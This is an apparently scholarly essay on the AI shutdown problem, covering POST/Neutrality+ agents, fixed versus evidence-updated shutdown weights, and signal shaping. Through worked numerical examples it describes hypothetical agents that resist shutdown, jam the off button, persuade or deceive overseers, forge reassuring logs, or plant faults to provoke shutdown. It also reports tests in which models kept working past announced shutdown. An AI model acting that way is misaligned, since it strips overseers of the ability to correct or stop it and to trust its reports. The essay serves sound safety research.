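# Updating an AI agent's shutdown prior on evidence about its overseers

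## Background: an agent that plans with fixed shutdown weights

A shutdown prior is the set of weights that an AI agent gives to the possible times of its own shutdown when it compares actions. The weights need not match what the agent believes about those times, and some proposed designs deliberately keep them fixed. An agent that plans with fixed weights gains nothing, by its own calculation, from changing the real chance of shutdown, so it has no reason to stop its overseers from using the off switch. It also ignores every warning of an early shutdown when it plans, so a designer may want weights that respond to evidence about the overseers. But the agent can influence what its overseers say and do, and weights that respond to this evidence give it a reason to do so.

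### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) posed the problem behind these designs. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes it as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues studied a model in which the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score that rewards its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and rewards shutting down if somebody does. They proved that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss on its ordinary goal to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If the reward is too high, the agent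 will accept such a loss to make a press more likely, and might deliberately do harm to provoke one. Thornley extended the result to a wider class of agents and found that more patient agents, which care more about later timesteps, will sacrifice more now to control the button later.

Researchers disagree about how far real systems behave this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models that have since been superseded. The three most capable kept working past an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. In a follow-up, a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad concludes that such tests provide little evidence about catastrophic cases. The theorems describe what an agent with certain preferences would do, so they depend on agents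 having those preferences but not on the results of these tests.

### POST and Neutrality+

One solution, proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its trajectory-length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For example, a money-making agent with POST prefers a one-day life in which it earns $2 to a one-day life in which it earns $1. It has no preference between either of these and a two-day life, whatever it would earn in the two-day life. "Preference" here means reliable choice, so an agent without a preference sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other.

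An agent can rarely choose its exact trajectory. Instead, it chooses among lotteries, which spread probability over many trajectories of different lengths. Thornley uses an ice-cream shop to connect preferences over trajectories to choices among lotteries. A customer gets a free scoop, and a spinning wheel picks the flavor. If the customer has no preference among the flavors on the wheel, they will not pay the server a dollar to bias the spin. Similarly, an agent with no preference among trajectory lengths will not give up anything to shift probability from one length to another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality.

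Neutrality leaves many choices open, because one option is often better at a short length and another at a long one. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, settles them. Let Xᵢ stand for option X given that the trajectory-length turns out to be i, and let uᵢ(Xᵢ) be the utility the agent expects in that case. If X and Y give some probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

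Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ).

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer compares Σᵢ p(i | X) uᵢ(Xᵢ) with the same sum for Y, where p(i | X) is the probability of length i if the agent chooses X. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ adds up the utility it expects at each length without weighting it by that probability. Thornley's derivation of Neutrality+ from Neutrality requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths and two assumptions about consistent choice, one of which is that preferences are transitive.

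The effect is easiest to see when the agent's goals are bad. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and recognizes that people want to shut it down. It can let them, or it can use one paperclip's worth of resources to resist, which makes it much more likely to run for longer.

| | Length 1: paperclips (probability) | Length 2: paperclips (probability) | Expected paperclips | Sum ignoring probabilities |
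|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) | 1.8 | 2 |

The ordinary maximizer resists because Resist has the higher expected value, 1.8 against 1.2. But at each length, Allow yields one more paperclip than Resist. Resist's advantage comes entirely from making the longer life more likely, which an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ does not count as a reason to resist. That agent therefore allows shutdown, even though its goal is worthless to the people around it. Thornley argues that nearly all resistance similarly reduces what the agent achieves at each length, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that it could have spent on its goal.

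This form of reasoning has a bad reputation. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who argues that he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he is jailed, forgetting that people are jailed for not paying. Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The dodger's argument fails because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The POST-agent has no corresponding preference for a long life over a short one, so its reasoning doesn't neglect anything it cares about.

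That answers the charge that the agent reasons badly, but its user may still lose out. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 99 percent if it steals and 1 percent if it works honestly. The user can expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft, but the agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down without resistance and retrain it to disvalue stealing. This is a fair reply for faults that people notice in time, though the user still bears the loss from the first mistake.

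### Utility scales as weights

The designer can choose how likely the agent acts as if each trajectory length is, even when the agent's utilities are summed across lengths without explicit weights. Preferences among trajectories of one length fix a utility function only up to its zero point and unit, so they don't determine how much a dollar in a short trajectory counts relative to a dollar in a long one. Thornley sets this ratio through training. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of a short trajectory with $1 or a long one with nothing, and another gives an even chance of a short trajectory with nothing or a long one with $1. An agent that is indifferent between these lotteries values a dollar equally at both lengths. If the designer wants the agent to act as if the short trajectory were half as likely as the long one, training should make an extra $1 in the short trajectory count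 as much as an extra 50 cents in the long one.

The post *Utility vs Probability* gives the algebra for any event X that an AI cannot affect. The advantage of action α over action ω is

P(X) × (α's advantage if X) + P(not X) × (α's advantage if not X).

Doubling the odds of X doubles the first term relative to the second, and so does leaving the probabilities alone and doubling all utilities in worlds where X happens. The AI makes the same choices in both cases, but the second method doesn't give it a false belief. The post warns that the zero point also matters when the AI can affect whether X happens, because adding a constant to the utility of every X-world gives the AI an incentive to make X happen. Neutrality+ avoids this problem because the options share the same lengths and the sum contains no probabilities, so a constant added at one length raises both sides of the comparison equally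 and cancels.

*Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) had already described the same redundancy for an AI unsure which of several moral outlooks to follow. The AI's decisions depend only on the product of each outlook's probability and the scale of its utility function. The paper calls this product, rescaled so that the products for all the outlooks sum to one, the outlook's loudness. Shutdown weights, like loudnesses, have the mathematical form of a probability distribution but do not measure what anyone believes.

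The agent can therefore hold accurate beliefs while it plans with the wrong odds. It may know that an action would make early shutdown likely, but it doesn't use that knowledge when it compares its options. Thornley considers this an advantage over schemes that would teach an agent that shutdown is impossible. A capable agent might discover that the belief was false, or might protect it by distorting other beliefs, even those about physics.

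### Conditioning and intervening

The standard rule for revising the weights in response to evidence is Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that storms come on one day in five, and that a barometer falls on 90 percent of mornings before a storm and on 30 percent of other mornings. The odds of a storm start at 1 to 4. A falling barometer is three times as likely before a storm, so the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. Revising the odds this way is called conditioning on the evidence, which means keeping only the cases in which the evidence occurs and asking how often the hypothesis holds among them.

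Conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Thornley uses this to justify requiring that options have the same possible lengths. An agent that ruled out some length could never again consider it possible, whatever it saw, so a competent agent will give each length a nonzero probability whichever action it takes.

Now suppose that someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand. The chance of a storm stays at one in five, because the weather didn't move the needle. Supposing that a variable is set from outside is called intervening on it, and is usually written do(...). An intervention cuts the variable off from its normal causes but keeps its effects. Learning that a shutdown button was pressed differs from intervening on it in the same way. An agent that learns its overseers pressed the button has evidence that they saw something they disliked,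 but it learns nothing about them by supposing the button pressed by intervention.

Neutrality+ drops the probability of each length, but it still conditions on the length when it calculates expected utility, so the agent can treat the length as evidence about other things. Thornley gives a variant of the paperclip case in which the agent would take surviving a second timestep after resisting as a sign of its own power, and would therefore expect ten paperclips at that length instead of two. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, the totals are now 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so Neutrality+ no longer keeps the agent from resisting. Thornley thinks such cases will seldom matter, because surviving after hardly trying would be an even better sign of power. The agent would therefore favor a token effort, which would almost certainly fail. This limits the damage, but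 the problem remains. Conditioning on length also permits what Soares and colleagues called managing the news, in which an agent arranges for shutdown to coincide with bad outcomes.

### The 2014 proposal

The idea of planning with a fixed chance of shutdown is older than POST. It appeared in the comments under So8res (2014), *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, the post in which Nate Soares announced the corrigibility paper on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called lackofcheese suggested that the agent choose its first action as though it would have to shut down with a fixed probability p, whatever it observed. Write N for the agent's score on its ordinary goal, S for its score on shutting down properly, and N* and S* for the best scores that its final action could achieve. The proposed utility is then

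- (1 − p)N + pS* if nobody presses the button;
- pS + (1 − p)N* if somebody does.

The final action can change only the term without a star, so the agent shuts down after a press and keeps working otherwise. When it picks its first action, however, it expects (1 − p)N* + pS* from any given observation, whether or not that observation counts as a press, so it gains nothing by influencing how the observation is classified. The S* term also gives it some reason to remain able to shut down. An agent that plans as if shutdown will never come lacks that reason, and Thornley makes this criticism of several earlier designs.

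So8res recast the proposal as a causal intervention. If the button is not pressed, the agent adds to N the score S it would expect under do(press). If the button is pressed, it adds to S the score N it would expect under do(no press). The number p is no longer needed because, as before, rescaling a score is equivalent to changing its weight, so a designer who wants shutdown to weigh twice as much can double S.

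Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, soon found a problem with the intervention. Suppose the overseers press the button, and someone offers the agent two units of N if there was no press, in exchange for one unit now. If "press" means the physical act, the agent declines, because under do(no press) it still believes that human hands pushed the button and so expects to receive nothing. If "press" means the internal variable that the intervention sets, the agent expects a net gain of one unit under do(no press), so it accepts and in reality loses a unit for nothing. So8res conceded the point. Intervening on a variable stops the agent from using it to infer its causes, but still changes anything downstream, so an outsider who can make a reward depend on that variable can exploit the agent.

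### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an agent's overseers will shut it down either tonight or tomorrow. The agent can finish a small job now or spend the day on a larger one that yields nothing until tomorrow. Let w be the weight the agent gives to being shut down tonight.

| | Shutdown tonight | Shutdown tomorrow | Value with weight w on tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 4 | 6 | 6 − 2w |
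| Invest | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Invest is worth more than Finish when 10 − 10w is greater than 6 − 2w, which happens when w is below 0.5. At 0.5 the options tie, since their unweighted sums, 4 + 6 and 0 + 10, are equal. The designer has fixed w at 0.2, which in the terms of Neutrality+ means that a unit gained tonight counts for a quarter of a unit gained tomorrow. Finish is then worth 5.6 and Invest 8, so the agent invests.

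Suppose that the real chance of shutdown tonight is also 0.2, and that the agent could cut it to 0.05 by jamming the button, losing half a unit no matter which night shutdown comes. An ordinary maximizer would jam the button, because that would raise the value of investing from 8 to 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. The agent with the fixed weight would not, because its weight on shutdown tonight would stay at 0.2 and jamming would lower the value of investing from 8 to 7.5. It would also keep investing after a credible warning that shutdown was coming tonight.

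## Deciding whether the weights should respond to evidence

### What fixed weights cost

Suppose the overseers in the running example have decided to stop the agent, which makes shutdown tonight 90 percent likely, and the agent has read the message in which they agreed on it. The agent updates its beliefs but not its weights, so it still scores Invest at 8 and Finish at 5.6, and it invests. With a 90 percent chance of shutdown, Invest is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and Finish is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2. The agent therefore loses 3.2 units in expectation by ignoring the message.

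Choosing a better fixed weight does not help much, because the agent invests every day if the weight is below 0.5 and finishes every day if it is above. Suppose the overseers decide to stop the agent on one day in eight, and the chance of shutdown that night is 0.1 on the other days, which gives 0.2 overall. An agent that always invests then averages 8 units a day, and one that always finishes averages 5.6. An agent that finished on days with a warning and invested on the rest would average 8.4, which is 5 percent more than always investing. The gain would be larger if warnings were common or if half-finished work did harm, and it would be zero if the same action were best with or without a warning.

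An agent with fixed shutdown weights disregards only evidence about when somebody will send the shutdown signal. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal telling the agent to shut down, so a crash or a flat battery does not change the trajectory-length. He imagines a trash-collecting robot that can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance that a car wrecks it, or wait one timestep for the traffic to clear. The shutdown signal will come at timestep 5 either way. Crossing at once yields 4 units or nothing, an average of 2, while waiting yields 3, so the robot waits. The agent can likewise act on a storm forecast or a low battery.

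### The coin, the staple and the paperclip

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* proposes a rule under which an AI chooses as though its actions could not affect some variable, such as whether a shutdown button is pressed. A commenter tried the rule on a small case. The AI sees the result of a fair coin toss, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone then presses the button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it is not, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

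The AI ought to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the rule supposes the button set from outside, with an even chance of each state, and under that supposition the coin carries no information about the button. The score of a plan is therefore

½ × (α × chance that the plan makes a paperclip + β × chance that it makes a staple).

With α = 3 and β = 2, the four possible plans come out as follows.

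| Plan | Score under the rule | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclip after heads, staple after tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple after heads, paperclip after tails | 1.25 | 0 |

The AI always makes paperclips. Worse, the rule gives the same score to the plan that always succeeds and the plan that always fails. The right plan gets the top score only when α equals β, and then all four plans tie.

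An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and weights the two outcomes equally makes the same mistake once it has seen the coin. It counts 3 for a paperclip and 2 for a staple, so it makes a paperclip even after tails, when it knows a press is almost impossible. Before the toss, it would have planned well. Neutrality+ conditions on when shutdown comes, and in every life with a press the coin has landed heads, so the right plan scores 3 + 2 = 5, against 3 for always making paperclips. But the agent drops that plan after seeing tails. Letting it bind itself in advance would fix this case, but managing the news requires the same ability.

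Someone in the thread replied that the AI was doing what its designers had asked, because the coin matters only through the button and the designers wanted the AI to ignore whatever works through the button. The answer was that the case shows a further requirement, that the AI should react to the precursors of shutdown and limit the damage without trying to influence shutdown itself. The commenters did not know whether any robust design could meet this requirement, and said that if none could, they would like to find that out.

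### Winding down early

People in the thread were motivated more by safety than by output. One commenter imagined an AI that sees signs of a coming shutdown, guesses that its goal is wrong, and immediately starts a safe shutdown procedure to avoid further damage. A commenter under a follow-up post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, thought that basing the probability of a button press on the evidence so far would have another benefit, because the AI would put more effort into watching the button when shutdown looked near.

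Whether a higher weight on early shutdown makes an agent wind down depends on what the agent values when shutdown comes. Taylor and Olah's post includes a ten-step game in which the AI scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one point per step spent switched off if somebody does. Leaving aside plans that tamper with the button, suppose the AI gives a press the weight p. Making n paperclips and then switching off is worth roughly

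(1 − p)n + p(10 − n).

The best n is 10 when p is below one half and 0 when p is above it. In this game, a warning that raises p above one half makes the AI switch itself off immediately, as the commenter hoped.

Neutrality+ doesn't reward an agent for being off. If a warning raises the weight the agent puts on shutdown tonight, the agent favors whatever yields utility soonest. In the running example, that is the harmless small job. An agent with bad goals might choose a quick theft over a slow scheme. So updating the weights shortens the agent's planning horizon, and any caution has to come from its utilities.

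An agent can also infer "I am probably doing harm" from "they want to stop me" without changing its weights. Thorstad points out that an agent that receives a shutdown request learns that shutdown is more likely and that continuing may turn out very badly. He suggests that many agents would then prefer to shut down, given how bad a catastrophe would be. The second piece of information changes the utility that the agent expects at each trajectory-length, so an agent with fixed weights can act on it fully if it cares about the harm. A paperclip maximizer does not care, and raising its weight on early shutdown would not change that. The safety case for updating is therefore weaker than the thread suggests, and the case from wasted work is sounder.

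### A warned agent that keeps investing

Thornley claims several advantages for his proposal, including one over earlier designs by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman. Agents built to those designs act as if they were certain they will never be shut down, so they make long-term investments even when shutdown is extremely likely to come before the investments pay off.

One of his own cases shows how far a Neutrality+ agent avoids this. The agent can Exploit, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or Invest, which earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second if the agent is still running. The chance of early shutdown is 1 percent. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. This is sensible because Invest has an expected value of $2.97 and Exploit has one of $1.

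If the overseers now tell the agent that they will stop it after the first timestep, and the chance of early shutdown rises to 99 percent, Invest is worth three cents. The scores contain no probabilities, so they are still 2 and 3, and the agent invests. The objection to Armstrong and Holtman applies here too.

Thornley's design lets the designer choose the weight w given to early shutdown, which is in effect fixed at zero in Armstrong's and Holtman's designs. Exploit is worth 1 and Invest is worth 3(1 − w), so the agent exploits whenever w exceeds two thirds. But a designer who sets w above two thirds to cover the case with a warning gives up $1.97 in the ordinary case. Thornley's argument that these agents can be useful depends on the designer setting a low probability of early shutdown, and that setting is wrong when there is a credible warning.

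Complete certainty of early shutdown is an exception. Neutrality+ sums only over lengths that have some chance of occurring, so the longer life would drop out of the sum and the agent would exploit. At 99.9999 percent certainty, the agent still invests. Thornley argues that an agent can never reconsider a length it has ruled out, so a competent agent should not reach complete certainty.

### Reasons to leave the weights fixed

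Some of the agent's losses do not come from ignoring evidence, so updating would not prevent them. In Thornley's Work or Steal case, for example, the agent steals for an extra dollar although theft will almost certainly get it shut down early. If early shutdown has weight w, Work is worth 1 + 100(1 − w) and Steal is worth 2 + 100(1 − w), so Steal is worth a dollar more whatever w is. Only an agent that counted its own effect on shutdown would choose Work, and counting that effect is what gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown.

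Thorstad argues that there is no upper limit on how much an agent can lose by being neutral about how long it runs. He describes an agent that collects coins on a small grid for two timesteps, or for five if it first steps on a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent presses the button because the longer game lets it collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length takes the short game about half the time, however many coins the designer adds to the long one. Thorstad calls losses of this kind a safety tax. Updating on outside evidence could at best recover the part of the loss that comes from ignoring warnings.

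Thornley's remedy, retraining, does work in Work or Steal. Once the agent cares about breaking the law, stealing is worth 0 instead of 2 at the first timestep, and Work is worth a dollar more than Steal at each trajectory length. On this view, the designers must get POST right the first time but can correct everything else by trial and error.

Retraining works less well for ignored warnings than for stealing. Stealing was a mistake whenever the agent had the choice, so a single change to its preferences removes it. But investing is right on seven days in eight, so retraining the agent to invest less would make it invest too little on those days. Retraining it to invest less only after a warning would make its preferences depend on the warning.

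Fixed weights are also much simpler to train. Thornley's training only has to instil one exchange rate for each pair of lengths. If a warning moved the weight in the running example to 0.9, the agent would have to treat a unit tonight as worth nine units tomorrow instead of a quarter of a unit. To produce such changes, the designer would need to train a separate rate for each kind of evidence, or train a general rule for revising the rate and trust the agent to apply it to evidence nobody foresaw.

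An agent with responsive weights may not want to keep them, either. The commenter who liked the idea of letting the evidence so far set the probability of a press also worried that this design might be unstable. If the agent plans as though shutdown were independent of everything it will observe, a later switch from Invest to Finish looks like a loss of 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 units by its present weights. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself so that its weights stay at 0.2. An agent that accepts from the start that warnings predict shutdown lacks this reason, but it may have a motive for signal shaping, which means influencing its overseers in order to change its own weights. Fixed weights remove that motive because they don't respond to what the overseers do.

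### Meeting the need without touching the weights

A designer who wants less wasted work can require the agent to keep its work in a state that is safe to leave at any time. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) lists three conditions for what it calls shutdown instructability: the agent always shuts down on request, it makes sure that a request comes whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting down is never harmful. The third condition requires the agent's affairs to be in order whenever the request arrives, whatever the agent has forecast.

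A third option in the running example could be to do the larger job in stages, with usable results along the way, yielding 3 units if shutdown comes tonight and 9 if it comes tomorrow. At a weight of 0.2 this is worth 7.8, just less than Invest. If the designer trains the agent to count an abandoned half-finished job as −2 instead of 0, Invest drops to 7.6 and the agent works in stages. On a day when shutdown tonight is 90 percent likely, working in stages is really worth 3.6, most of the way from the 1 unit that Invest originally yielded to the 4.2 that Finish would yield. The agent gets this improvement without changing its weight in response to evidence. Working in stages every day gives up a little output whenever shutdown doesn't come that night, but in many jobs saving work regularly and leaving notes for a successor would take little effort. The method does badly where orderly work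 is slow or where, as in a surgical operation, there is no good place to stop halfway.

The overseers can also tell the agent what to do. If they know they will stop it tonight, they can say "finish the small job", and an agent that follows instructions will do so whatever its weights. This works only if the agent obeys, and in current tests obedience is common but sensitive to wording. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad reviews, an instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its resistance to 2 percent. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agent check that a request is genuine before it stops or carries on. The reasons agents gave for carrying on included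 putting the task first.

Instructions to wrap up create a milder form of the dilemma that Soares and colleagues found for the shutdown button. Suppose training makes the agent dislike investing after the overseers give this instruction. At a weight of 0.2, the dislike must exceed 2.4 units, or the agent will invest anyway. But then the instruction lowers the best score the agent can get from 8 to 5.6, so the agent would sacrifice up to 2.4 units to prevent the instruction. If training instead rewards finishing when told, a reward of 3 raises the score for Finish to 8.6, and the agent gains by provoking the instruction. Only a reward of exactly 2.4 leaves the agent indifferent to whether the overseers give the instruction. Fixed weights don't prevent this problem, because the agent gains without changing the trajectory-length.

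If the agent dodges an instruction to wrap up, its overseers lose some work but can still switch it off. Instructions and orderly habits are therefore the better first resort when the overseers know their plans and can state them. Updating the weights adds the most earlier, when the overseers are uneasy but undecided and the agent could infer a likely shutdown from their questions, their audits or the tone of their messages. However, an agent that talks to its overseers every day can easily influence all three.

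## How ordinary updating rewards the agent for shaping signals

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule starts with weights μ(t) on the possible shutdown times t. It then receives a signal o, such as a remark in a meeting or an entry in a maintenance calendar, and replaces its weights with μ(t | o), the weights conditional on that signal. After that it takes whichever option scores best under the new weights. Call this best score V(o). An action a that the agent takes before the signal arrives is then worth

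Σₒ p(o | a) V(o),

minus the cost of the action. Here p(o | a) is the agent's realistic estimate of how likely each signal is if it takes that action.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives almost the same formula for the value of running a free experiment before a decision. He multiplies the probability of each result by the best expected utility available after that result, and adds up the products. Unlike the experimenter in his formula, who cannot change the chances of the results, the agent can change the chances of its signals. Because the signals set the weights, the agent's actions now affect the weights it ends up with.

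*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule of the same form. Its agents learn a reward function, the score they are supposed to maximize, while acting on it, and they rate each plan by the reward function they will have learned at the end. Changing a shutdown weight is equivalent to rescaling a utility, so much of the work on such agents also applies to shutdown weights.

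### Paying for calm or for alarm

In the running example, Finish is worth 6 − 2w and Invest is worth 10 − 10w, where w is the weight on shutdown tonight. Suppose the agent will learn later this morning whether the overseers intend to stop it. If they do, w becomes 0.9, so the agent finishes the small job and V is 4.2. If they intend to let it continue, w becomes 0.1, so the agent invests and V is 9. The overseers have a 70 percent chance of deciding to stop the agent if it does nothing, and a 10 percent chance if it first persuades them to let it continue.

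| | Chance of a stop intention | Average weight on tonight after the signal | Expected score before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.7 | 0.66 | 5.64 |
| Persuade | 0.1 | 0.18 | 8.52 |

If the agent gives up 1 unit of value to persuade, it expects a score of 7.52, compared with 5.64 if it does nothing. It would give up as much as 2.88, which is the fall in the chance of a stop intention (0.6) times the gap between the two values of V (4.8). With its weight fixed at 0.2, it would score 8 with or without the conversation, so it would give up nothing to have it. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs would also give up as much as 2.88, so in this case updating removes all the protection that fixed weights gave.

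Ordinary updating can also remove the button's protection against tampering. Seeing a jammed button is evidence about when shutdown will come. An agent that lowers its weight on shutdown when it sees the jammed button gains by jamming it, just as the ordinary maximizer did in the earlier calculation. A designer would therefore want the weights to respond, at most, to evidence about what the overseers intend, though the agent would still have an incentive to persuade them.

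The agent can also gain by making shutdown look more likely. Suppose its only task today is worth 9 if it is stopped tonight and 4 if it is stopped tomorrow, perhaps because it must deal with the task's leftovers if it is still running. The task is worth 8.5 when w, the probability of being stopped tonight, is 0.9, and 4.5 when w is 0.1, a difference of 4. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 in value to raise the chance of a stop intention from 0.3 to 0.9. A few suspicious log entries or a small deliberate fault might be enough to do this.

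Thorstad omits the requirement not to cause shutdown requests from his version of the shutdown problem, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. That is reasonable for an agent that reports a real danger. But this agent raises the alarm because stopping early suits its task, and it would do so even if there were no danger.

Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child choosing a career shows how odd these incentives are. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine 1. The child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from medicine, even though the penalty leaves the child worse off whichever career turns out to be right.

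The persuading agent makes the same kind of trade. Whichever night it is shut down, it ends up one unit worse off than if it had done the same job without the conversation. Neutrality rules out such trades when the weights are fixed.

### When the average weight cannot move

Updating does not always create this incentive. The post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that, by the laws of probability, the average of the beliefs someone might hold after looking at the evidence must equal the belief they hold beforehand. It gives the example of witch trials, where an accused woman's flight was treated as proof of her guilt, but if she stayed, the devil was said to have detained her. Both outcomes cannot be evidence of guilt, because if one raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

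The proof for shutdown weights takes one line. Multiply each revised weight by the probability of the signal that leads to it, and add up:

Σₒ μ(o) μ(t | o) = Σₒ μ(t and o) = μ(t).

The same holds for every action if the agent predicts its signals from μ and μ makes the time of shutdown independent of the agent's actions. If an action changes which signals arrive, it also changes what the agent infers from them, so the average weight stays the same.

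Suppose w starts at 0.2, and a stop signal moves it to 0.9 while a continue signal moves it to 0.1. These values average to 0.2 only if the stop signal has a one in eight chance. An agent that predicts its signals this way expects to score 0.125 × 4.2 + 0.875 × 9 = 8.4. Suppose the agent could talk the overseers out of half of their stop signals. Under μ this doesn't prevent any shutdowns, so more of them will follow a continue signal. A continue signal therefore lowers the weight only to about 0.15, and the expected score falls to 8.2. Persuasion makes the signals less informative, so the agent has no reason to attempt it even if it takes no effort.

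This agent does want better warnings. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) presents a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never lowers the expected score of an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. In the running example, knowing for certain when shutdown would come would raise the agent's expected score to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8, so it would give up as much as 0.4 in expected score to replace its imperfect signal with a perfect one.

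In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result for agents that treat human feedback as evidence about a goal they cannot alter. If the feedback has no other effect on the world, all such an agent can want from it is more information about the goal. They warn that even this could lead an agent to forcefully interrogate its user.

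The problem arises when the agent updates one model but predicts its signals with another. In the persuasion example, the weight it updates for a stop intention starts at 0.2, but its realistic model assigns that intention a probability of 0.7. It therefore expects the weight after the signal to average 0.66 without persuasion and 0.18 with it. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves a general result about such disagreements. If Anne and Bob start with different beliefs, then under certain conditions Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's estimate closer to her own. Here the realistic model corresponds to Anne's beliefs and the shutdown weights to Bob's.

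Starting the weights at 0.66, to match the agent's beliefs, would not solve the problem, because persuasion would still lower the average to 0.18. The realistic model lets the agent's actions change the overseers' decision, and so the time of shutdown. As Neth notes, Good's theorem does not apply when the agent's actions are correlated with the facts it is learning about.

A commenter in the thread *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, which concerns a method by which robots learn human preferences, says that manipulative learning would be prevented if the agent's actions did not cause whatever it learns about, for instance because that was settled before the agent first acted. Thorstad's model meets this condition because the humans send or withhold a shutdown request, and the agent updates, before it chooses what to do about the button. But an agent that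 runs for months acts before most of the requests it will receive, so its actions could affect them.

An AI can still manipulate what it learns when the average stays constant. One example from the same thread is an AI that forces a human to answer a question at random, which leaves the expected answer unchanged but isn't learning. The post *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* describes an AI that can keep each moral code as likely as before while changing how the codes correlate with other facts, such as which task is easy. It proposes that the AI's actions should also leave the probability of combined claims unchanged, such as the claim that the right task is the hard one. A shutdown agent might similarly keep stop signals equally frequent but steer them towards days when it has only quick jobs to do, which is close to managing the news.

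### Forged messages and changed minds

An agent could shape its signals by forging a message or by changing what the overseers intend. Bayes' rule gives some protection against forgery. Suppose the odds that the overseers mean to stop start at 7 to 3, and that they send a reassuring message 90 percent of the time when they mean to continue and 10 percent of the time when they mean to stop. A genuine reassurance lowers the odds to 7 to 27, a probability of about 21 percent. But a message the agent wrote itself would appear whatever the overseers intended, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 and the agent gains nothing by forging it.

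This protection depends on the agent considering where the message came from. If a designer programs the weight to drop to 0.1 whenever a reassurance appears in the log, the agent has a reason to write reassurances there itself.

The agent may not need to forge evidence. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes an AI that is unsure whether it should bake cakes or cause deaths, where causing deaths is easier. It can ask any of a hundred people called Harry, who will answer "cake", or the one Gertrude, who will answer "death". If the AI treats the first answer as final, it has a reason to look for Gertrude, because her answer favors the easier option. If it updates properly and knows in advance what each person will say, it learns nothing by asking her.

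Proper updating also requires a good model of how the overseers behave, including when the agent has tampered with them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply this model, since the agent never observes the true goal and cannot check the feedback against it. A natural choice is to assume that people pursue what they want more or less rationally. Feedback that the agent has corrupted may not fit that assumption, and the agent may then treat it as genuine.

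On the other hand, an agent that is too suspicious ignores real warnings. In one of Neth's cases, an assistant called Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. If Alice's answer has a 2 percent chance of misrepresenting what she wants, Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Because he was so confident beforehand, the chance that a refusal is a mistake is higher than 2 percent, and he has little to lose by booking wrongly. An agent that is confident it will keep running could dismiss a sincere warning in the same way, and the designer would lose the intended benefit of updating.

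Bayes' rule gives no protection when the agent really changes the overseers' minds. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a coin lying on a rock. An observer can visit the coin in an hour and has to estimate which side will be up an hour after that. The observer starts at one half and updates on what the coin shows. If they may turn the coin over during the visit, they can choose the answer, and it will be correct. An observer who turns the coin to heads has no reason to discount the evidence, because the coin really does show heads.

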